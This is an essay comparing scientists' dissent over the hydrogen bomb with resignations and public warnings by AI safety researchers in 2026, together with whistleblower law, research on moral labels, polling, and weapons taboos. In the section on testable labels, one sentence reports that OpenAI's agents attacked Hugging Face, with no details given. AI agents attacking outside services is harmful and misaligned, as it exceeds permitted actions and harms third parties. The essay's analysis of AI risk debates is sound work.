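In November 1953 William Borden, who had run the staff of Congress's atomic energy committee, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, offered him the chance to resign quietly as a consultant, but Oppenheimer demanded a hearing.

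Most of the charges against Robert Oppenheimer concerned Communist friends, relatives and donations. The Atomic Energy Commission had known about many of these when it cleared him in 1947. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, partly on moral grounds, had continued to oppose it after Truman decided to develop it, and had discouraged other scientists from working on it.

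The hearing lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The commission's lawyer confronted Oppenheimer with a letter from Glenn Seaborg, the adviser who had been in Europe in October 1949. Seaborg had written that, much as he deplored the prospect, he could not conclude that the country should not build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's report mentioned Seaborg's absence but not his letter. Oppenheimer also admitted having lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union. This was the most serious evidence against him, though it was unrelated to the hydrogen bomb. Teller testified that he considered Oppenheimer loyal but would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and therefore trusted more.

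Vannevar Bush, who had led wartime research, warned the three-man hearing board that it seemed to be trying Oppenheimer for his opinions. Rabi reminded the board of what Oppenheimer had given the country, including the atomic bomb, and asked, "what more do you want, mermaids?" The board found Oppenheimer loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing" and complained that he had not supported the programme enthusiastically. This standard would have disqualified almost anyone who gave unwelcome advice, because an adviser can follow a decision he disagrees with but cannot honestly be enthusiastic about it.

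The five commissioners upheld the result by four to one on 29 June, a day before his clearance was due to expire. The majority based their decision on his character and associations and said they were not judging his advice on the bomb. The dissenter, Smyth, had opposed the bomb with him in 1949.

Seven other advisers had opposed the crash programme in 1949, and none of them lost his clearance. Rabi even succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. So the advice alone was not enough to ruin anyone. Oppenheimer was also vulnerable because of his political past, but the government had tolerated much of it for years, and probably would not have reopened the matter if he had not made powerful enemies over the hydrogen bomb and other weapons policies. Conant may have suffered a smaller loss. According to some accounts that Galison and Bernstein mention, his opposition to the bomb kept him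 from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences.

On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance, finding that the commission had broken its own rules. The FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers, who could not see much of the evidence. The annulment repaired Oppenheimer's reputation, but he had died in 1967, and it came too late to reassure the scientists who had seen what could happen to an adviser.

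### Would waiting have cost much?

Herbert York was the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, which the government founded in 1952 after Teller lobbied for it. In his 1975 Scientific American article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York argued that Truman could safely have taken the committee's advice. The summary above the article calls the committee's opposition "basically correct".

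York considered what would probably have happened if the United States had held back from building the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel, yielding about 400 kilotons, in August 1953, and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The 1953 test would have alerted the Americans, and York thought they could then have built their own hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union, or at worst shortly afterwards. In the meantime, they would have had a 500-kiloton fission bomb, tested in November 1952, which could destroy the centre of any city. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so the 10-megaton hydrogen bomb tested that same month would destroy only about seven times as large an area.

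An obvious reply is that Truman, unlike York, did not know the Soviet dates. In mid-1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most probably come in 1953, but it came within weeks. Anyone who had just seen that forecast fail had good reason not to stake the country's safety on another one. York also assumed that American scientists would have found the 1951 design when they needed it, which no one could have guaranteed.

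These are serious objections, though York's case does not rest entirely on hindsight. The commissioners told Truman in 1949 that hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase American retaliatory power by 1956, and that the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test. Even Strauss and Dean accepted both points. Truman therefore had some evidence at the time that the risk of waiting was acceptable, but he could not be sure.

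The benefit of waiting is less clear. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and would have pressed on. York's most pessimistic case already assumes this, so Sakharov's account does not refute him, but it suggests that American restraint would have delayed the weapon rather than prevented it. The main benefit would have been a few years in which to pursue Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a joint pledge not to develop such weapons. The chance of success was small with Stalin in power until March 1953, but if York was right, so was the risk of trying.

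### Leaving OpenAI

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he expected to lose made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

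Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not take back theirs, and released most of them from their promises. The pseudonymous blogger Gwern, a critic of OpenAI, writes that as of July 2025 the company could still forbid former employees to sell their equity. That power would matter a great deal because OpenAI's shares have no public market.

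Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI soon disbanded his team. Gizmodo lists later departures, including Miles Brundage, who had led work on the company's readiness for AGI, and Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on mental health. OpenAI disbanded a second alignment team in February 2026. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later resigned.

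Some of the people on the list may have left for ordinary reasons rather than in protest. But Hirschman worried that those who care most about an institution's decline may be among the first to leave, and that it then loses its best critics. OpenAI may have had this problem, because its new safety staff know less about what the company promised in earlier years.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

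Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to win the race themselves. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

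Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for Anthropic, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. His statement is useful evidence of what his colleagues believed, but not of any particular wrongdoing.

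Coxon's statement drew over 150 million views within days. Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed in their jobs. In his reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his explanation that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

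The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation (Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). His reaction is understandable, since few people would keep working for an airline if they thought its planes had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on board. But the comparison assumes that quitting would remove the danger. Hubinger works on making the systems safer, and if he is good at it, the danger might well be greater without him. He also spoke openly, unlike Oppenheimer and Conant, who stayed on their committee but kept quiet. His openness hurt Anthropic by revealing that the person in charge of alignment science saw no clear path to aligning superintelligence.

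David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, wrote in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and should work with the rigour of a nuclear plant (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

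Robinson's argument does not depend on any forecast about superintelligence. Trial and error works when errors are small and correctable, but not when a single error could be catastrophic, just as a virologist cannot safely learn how contagious a new virus is by releasing it. It is hard to know when AI reaches that point. OpenAI could reasonably answer that gradual releases have revealed problems it would not have found in the laboratory.

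Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). OpenAI did not disclose what the information was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three exposed a danger or broke a sensible rule. Either way, the case is likely to make other employees more careful about taking their concerns outside the company.

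### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on people who prioritize safety to quit frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that he long played down the risks of his own research because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all better information and more resources, but argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He rejects both the claim that America must beat China and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to win.

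Bengio openly acknowledges his interest in the answer. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wants these researchers to work there or at similar organisations. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. This gives his readers somewhere to go, and makes leaving more useful than giving up AI research altogether.

The case for staying is largely a version of the replaceability argument. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. The argument is plausible for one person, and it also explains why someone might join, as the philosopher Carlsmith did when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help shape the character of Anthropic's models. It is much weaker for someone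 whose job is to make the largest models more capable, as Coxon's was, because a less talented replacement would slow the race a little.

The argument that anyone who quits will be replaced also fails when many people act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. No resignation over safety has had a comparable effect, partly because employees have left one at a time. A credible threat by a few hundred researchers to leave unless the company slowed down could be much more powerful than their actual departure. But they would have to agree on a demand, and they have large financial reasons not to carry out the threat. Coxon urged researchers to use the moment "to call for different conditions", which they could do without leaving.

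Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He explained his decision in September, about two weeks after leaving and shortly before joining METR. He thinks the public will not demand restraint while only the companies can see how capable their newest systems are. The move meant giving up influence within one company, but he could still use what he knows to examine several, provided they let assessors in.

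### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some of these employees since January 2026. Developers of the largest models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and they may not use contracts to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

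The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who trained models, might not qualify. It applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to social media posts or disclosures to a newspaper or private safety organisation. Coxon's statement would have been a poor fit in any case, because he was objecting to the whole enterprise rather than to a specific danger the company was hiding. Other Californian laws protect employees more generally when they report that their employer has broken the law.

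US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law, or about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and neither could sign the protection away. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

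Federal securities law already gives employees some protection. Companies may not stop them from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and listed companies may not retaliate against those who report fraud on shareholders. Nolan points out that AI companies selling shares to the public must disclose their risks to investors. An employee who knows a company has misled investors about a danger may therefore have better protection than one who knows only that the danger exists.

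### What dissent changed in 1949 and in the AI companies

The advisers of 1949 did not stop the hydrogen bomb, but they helped move the decision from enthusiasts in Congress and the laboratories to the president, and the programme waited three months for his answer. They also left a record that York and others later used to argue about whether the president was right. But Oppenheimer's punishment showed every scientist who advised the government that they too might be punished for opposition, and nobody can know how many objections scientists kept to themselves afterwards.

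Dissent in AI companies has so far done more to protect dissenters than to slow development. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the reporting that followed helped end OpenAI's threat to vested equity, and lawmakers then began to protect employees who report dangers. But on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Dario Amodei published his call for pacing within a week of the resignation, but Coxon should not get most of the credit for it. Pachocki had already made a similar argument, and more than a thousand employees had signed the July petition.

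Objectors in AI companies are safer than Oppenheimer was. They can find well-paid work elsewhere, and millions of people may read what they write. But they can also leave to start another AI company, as Anthropic's founders did, which adds a competitor to the race they were worried about. Objectors to the hydrogen bomb could not do this in 1949, because the American government ran the country's only programme.

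On the other hand, nobody has to ask AI researchers for their opinion. In 1949 the government sought formal advice before committing to a crash programme, and its advisers could recommend against building the weapon at all. But they could not publish their advice, so voters never had a chance to consider it. Coxon and Robinson could speak freely in public, but their companies did not have to wait for an answer before training the next model.

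## How do moral labels change the debate?

Insiders who speak out cannot control how others describe them. On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, President Donald Trump wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. People who accept that description don't need to consider whether Coxon was right.

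### How a label works

Suppose a researcher estimates that a new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. An opponent can dispute the estimate, or can call her a "doomer", a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. If listeners accept the label, they judge her character instead of her estimate. A colleague who would put the chance at 3 per cent may then keep quiet, because even partial agreement could get him called a doomer too. The public then hears mostly from people who think disaster is nearly certain and people who think it is absurd, and may conclude that nobody holds a view in between.

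The label "accelerationist", for someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, can have the same effect on the other side. It groups people who see little danger with people who see great danger but fear a rival more.

Experiments support part of this account. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave people invented or unfamiliar scientific claims, each credited to a named researcher. Some claims came with a sentence attacking the study or the researcher. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale. The table gives the fall in support in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as a medium effect.

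| What the extra sentence alleged | 439 students | 199 adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in the study | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Faked data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Faked data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| A financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| A degree from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A reputation for sloppy work | 0.11 | 0.08 |

In a study by Barnes and colleagues, an alleged conflict of interest lowered participants' opinion of a claim about as much as a real flaw in the evidence, which the researchers had not expected. Doubts about competence had no significant effect. This may be why people in these debates accuse one another of greed more often than of stupidity. But the participants had no prior opinion on the subjects, one of which was foot powder. The accusations were also specific, and a moral label alone may have less effect.

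The best-studied label used on its own is "conspiracy theory". Wood's 2016 paper *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* reported that 150 people found theories no less likely when they were called "conspiracy theories" rather than "ideas". In a second experiment, 802 people read a news article about invented allegations, and the label again made no difference. *Is the label ‘conspiracy theory’ a cause or a consequence of disbelief* replicated the first result with 170 people. Its later experiments suggest that people attach the label to things they already disbelieve. According to BPS's *Labelling something a “conspiracy theory” does little to stop people*, listeners may also discount the label as biased because they know sceptics use it. Researchers still dispute whether the label affects belief.

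A label could silence people without persuading them. *Call it a conspiracy* suggests that the label "conspiracy theory" may make people less willing to voice a belief without making them give it up. In the interviews reported in *Beyond “Monologicality”?*, one participant called the phrase "a weapon to close down the conversation". *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* found that online commenters avoided applying it to their own views, and often argued when others did. These people have a reason to complain about the label, so their reactions are weak evidence of how much it suppresses speech. None of these studies tested "doomer" or "accelerationist".

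### Virus research

In July 2014, after the CDC's accidents with anthrax and bird flu, Marc Lipsitch and other scientists formed the Cambridge Working Group. They wanted to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had assessed the risks and benefits objectively. Within weeks, their opponents, including Ron Fouchier, responded by forming Scientists for Science. Its members were confident that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely, and considered such research essential for preventing and treating disease.

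The second group's name implied that the first was against science, although its members were scientists too. The two positions were compatible, since someone can believe that laboratories handle most dangerous pathogens safely and still want an assessment before the riskiest experiments. Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, signed both statements. The names did limited damage to the debate at this stage, because the two sides kept arguing about infection rates and vaccines, and in 2015 Lipsitch and Fouchier contributed to a joint article in Nature Reviews Microbiology.

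The argument over the origin of COVID-19 went much worse. In February 2020, 27 scientists wrote in The Lancet that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories" suggesting that the disease did not have a natural origin. Some people were then claiming that China had made the virus as a weapon. The statement applied the same label to that claim and to the possibility that a worker had caught the virus in a laboratory. Laboratory infections do happen, and they don't require a conspiracy.

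Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The signatories declared no competing interests, and The Lancet published a fuller disclosure only in June 2021. By then 18 scientists had written in Science that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable. They included Lipsitch and Ralph Baric, a pioneer of gain-of-function research. The Washington Post removed the words "conspiracy theory" from a 2020 article about a senator who had said the virus might have come from a laboratory, and Facebook stopped deleting posts that called the virus man-made.

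In 2025 WHO's advisers judged that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared enough data. The label was therefore a mistake whether or not the virus came from a laboratory. It also failed to convince the public. In a Politico–Harvard poll in mid-2021, 52 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans thought the virus had leaked from a laboratory. The label is more likely to have done damage among scientists and editors, who had more to lose by raising the question, though nobody has measured this.

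Partisanship came later. In a March 2023 Economist/YouGov poll, 53 per cent of Democrats and 85 per cent of Republicans said they believed the virus came from a laboratory. This poll and the earlier one asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the gap had grown.

"Gain-of-function" also became an accusation. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, a senior official at the NIH, told Senator Rand Paul that the agency had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Fauci was using the narrow definition in federal policy, while Paul meant any experiment that gives a virus new properties. In 2024 another NIH official told Congress that the agency had funded such research in the generic sense but not in the regulated one. A listener who did not know about the two definitions could easily conclude that somebody was lying.

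Britschgi (2025) points out in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that fears of gain-of-function research causing a pandemic were once mainstream. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all issued restrictions. By 2025 the health secretary and the director of the NIH were both asserting that the research had created the COVID-19 virus. The summary above Britschgi's article says the research "likely caused" the pandemic, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A virologist who wants tighter rules for a few experiments may now hesitate to say so, for fear of seeming to endorse that claim. But partisan anger also helped produce the May 2025 order, which the longtime critic Richard Ebright called a "major step".

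### Sacks, Amodei and the "hoax"

David Sacks is an investor who has served as Trump's AI adviser. In August 2026 he and another investor, Gavin Baker, attacked Dario Amodei on the podcast "All In". Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the vision "hubristic" and accused Amodei of regulatory capture, or using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

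In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's reply that Silicon Valley libertarians saw all regulation as capture, while many other people saw it as a limit on corporate power. Amodei thought both views were too simple because the effect of regulation depends on what the rules contain. Many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or covered only the most advanced models. Sacks answered that any AI agency would be a "DMV for AI" (the DMV is the state office where Americans queue for driving licences) and would hold the country back against China. Kahn replied that most people support licensing drivers.

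Sacks also made a better argument, that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". Elon Musk and Sam Altman had much the same fear about Google when they founded OpenAI. Sacks's argument is about who should control a very powerful technology, and someone who dismisses him as an accelerationist will miss it.

Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the consultant Eric Miller, sets out the charge of regulatory capture in more detail. Miller objects to three of Amodei's proposals:

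- Government power to block models that fail independent tests. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the testing, and that smaller firms relying on open models would be forced out.
- Compulsory safety procedures. Anthropic can pay people to comply with them, but a start-up of ten people cannot.
- Export controls on chips. Miller thinks they have pushed China into building a stronger chip industry.

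The exemptions largely answer the second objection. The third is a reason to doubt that the controls work, but not evidence that Amodei is being selfish. The first is the most serious, because an exemption for small companies doesn't help a small company whose open model reaches the frontier, and Anthropic has most reason to fear that kind of competitor. Miller's readers can check these points against an actual bill, whatever they think of Amodei.

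The language grew harsher after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial, called him "the most annoying CEO in the country" and a phony, and told technology leaders to "shut up and code". It also recalled President Truman's description of Robert Oppenheimer as a "crybaby scientist". The editorial also quotes a substantive argument from Sacks. He wrote that AI companies could slow down without anyone's permission and already had good commercial reasons to do so, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a company could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. This is plausible for harms that a court can trace and a company can pay for, but much less plausible for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

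Sacks accused Amodei of wanting rules because they would make Anthropic richer. Trump went further and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can hardly both enrich a company and bankrupt it, but each accusation gives listeners a reason to ignore the warning.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how the dispute became partisan. Trump grouped AI risk with climate change and the Russia investigation, and accused Democrats of stoking panic. Sacks said former Biden officials were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the election season. A Republican who took the warnings seriously could now seem disloyal.

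Trump later softened his position, so any supporter who had repeated that the danger was a hoax now had to explain why it needed managing. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, though he still opposed "any form of robust regulation".

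Critics of the AI companies also use moral labels, sometimes the same ones. Sacks had called the idea of Anthropic as the only private company left "hubristic", and Coxon used the same word for the company's belief that it had to win the race itself.

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, calls some AI executives "two-faced". It cites Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence but, according to the page, did not mention that threat to Congress in 2023. The page also argues that executives' motives cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, and asks readers to study the technology instead. Few people who use such labels are as open about their limits. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue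 of arguments about AI risk, includes one speaker who attributed fear of AI to male status anxiety and another who compared it to a new religion.

### Have the parties split?

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a mid-2025 Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, in which 51 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Democrats' concern had risen from 31 per cent in 2021, while Republicans' had fallen by nine points since 2023. The two parties' levels of concern may have matched only briefly, as they moved in opposite directions.

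That October, Clearer Thinking still found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. A gap has opened since, at least on extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about this rose from 42 per cent of liberals in 2023 to 61 per cent in its latest survey, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent. Conservative concern has hardly changed, so attacks on "doomers" do not seem to have reduced it. The gap may have opened because the attacks stopped conservative concern from growing, or because liberals reacted against Trump and his allies in the industry.

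Three polls followed Trump's "hoax" posts within two weeks. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online but does not name its pollster. Another was YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Labow (2026) reported the third, a survey of 2,140 adults, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Poll | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
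| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The parties disagree much more about how serious the danger is than about whether safety should come first. Even after the president called the danger a hoax, most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Nobody asked the same question just before and just after his posts, so these polls cannot show what effect he had. An earlier YouGov survey had found that 46 per cent of Democrats were worried about technology ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans.

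*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were less supportive of government regulation of AI than Democratic officials in 2022 and 2023, although by 2023 most Republicans supported it too. But in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where people chose between possible sets of rules, ideology did not strongly predict their preferences. People who saw AI as a risk favoured safety over innovation by a much wider margin than those who did not.

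Attacking the people who warn about AI may also fail to discredit their warnings. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Many people evidently distrust Amodei and Altman and still fear what they are building. They could take the charge that AI executives are greedy as an argument for regulation.

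### When condemnation holds a technology back

Moral condemnation can also restrain people who would otherwise use a weapon. The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that neither the cruelty of poison gas nor its military limits explain why states came to reject it, since they accepted other weapons that were just as cruel. States had agreed in 1899 not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, before such shells were in use. They banned chemical warfare again in 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War. Price argued that because governments had already marked gas as something civilised nations did not use, each use caused a scandal instead of making the next one easier.

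Fear of retaliation is the main rival explanation. The European powers did not use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, but Italy had used it in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. This pattern fits deterrence at least as well as it fits a taboo. Price answers that the taboo at first protected only countries that others regarded as civilised.

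Deterrence explains less in the cases that Nina Tannenwald studied in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although neither enemy had any. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented the restraint. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was constraining them.

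The public may feel the nuclear taboo less strongly than Tannenwald's account suggests. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans in 2013 about a strike on a terrorist laboratory. About one in five preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

The taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons restrained countries from using them far more than from building them. The United States and the Soviet Union made tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and kept large stocks of chemical weapons for decades. Using a weapon is a distinct, visible act, which makes it easier to condemn than years of laboratory work. With AI, many critics want to stop companies from training more powerful models, but training looks much the same from outside whether the model will design medicines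 or escape its operators' control.

### Labels that can be tested

Probably the most useful difference between condemning conduct and labelling people is that people can avoid the first by acting differently. A government could avoid the stigma of gas by not using it, and the rule applied to its friends as well as its enemies, but a researcher who thinks AI is dangerous can escape the word "doomer" only by changing her mind or hiding her view. When Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil in 1949, others could still argue with them about the bomb. Five years later the government was questioning Oppenheimer's character.

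A charge about motives can still be informative if it gives people something to check. Readers who see "regulatory capture" can look at a bill's exemptions, and a company that supports generous ones has at least a partial defence. "Reckless" is informative when the speaker names the precaution that somebody skipped. "Psyop" is close to useless because believers can treat any denial as part of the operation, so the accused cannot disprove it.

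The charge may also be true. Daszak did have an interest in how people saw the Wuhan laboratory, and readers of The Lancet needed to know that. Amodei would benefit from some of the rules he proposes. Such interests are good reasons to rely less on a person's word, but they don't weaken evidence that doesn't depend on it. For example, OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, regardless of what Amodei stands to gain from saying so.

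There are ways to make labels matter less. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* recommends adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design and carry out research together, partly because personal attacks may add to professors' fear of speaking. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that took a political side. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by siding with the participant's party but disagreeing with them, or by siding with the other party but agreeing with them. A Republican who warns about AI, or a safety researcher who opposes a badly written bill, might have a similar effect, though a conversation with a chatbot is very different from an election campaign.

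Lipsitch and Inglesby checked Fouchier's calculation and found gaps in it. They could have based their case against him on his patent and research funding, both of which he had disclosed, but knowing about the patent would not have helped anyone find those gaps.

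## When have builders held back?

Builders do sometimes stop, though condemnation has usually restrained the use of weapons more than their manufacture. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1974 molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments. In 2024 a group that included people who had hoped to create mirror-image bacteria asked that nobody ever make them.

### Nixon and biological weapons

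When Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, the United States had been developing biological weapons since the Second World War. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review that spring. In October the National Security Council staff summarised the review, which found that the weapons were cheap and highly toxic but unreliable and hard to control. Because disease takes time to appear, the government would be slow to detect a biological attack and even slower to respond with biological weapons of its own. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably make biological ones redundant. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility", and every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research.

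Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk leak, had told senators much the same in April. In testimony published as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he pointed out that germs do not damage missiles, so a country attacked with germs could still fire all its missiles. He thought it would be "absolutely lunatic" to attack a nuclear power this way. But he added that biological weapons had advantages for small or poor countries without nuclear weapons. By developing them, the United States would be perfecting a weapon of little use to itself that could be very useful to its weaker enemies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* considers this fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" a plausible motive for Nixon's decision.

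The two arguments seem to conflict, since a poor country would have little reason to build an unreliable weapon. According to the same article, secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. The arguments are easier to reconcile if the weapon was good enough to threaten a city but useless for disarming an opponent. In that case, it had low value only for countries that already had nuclear weapons.

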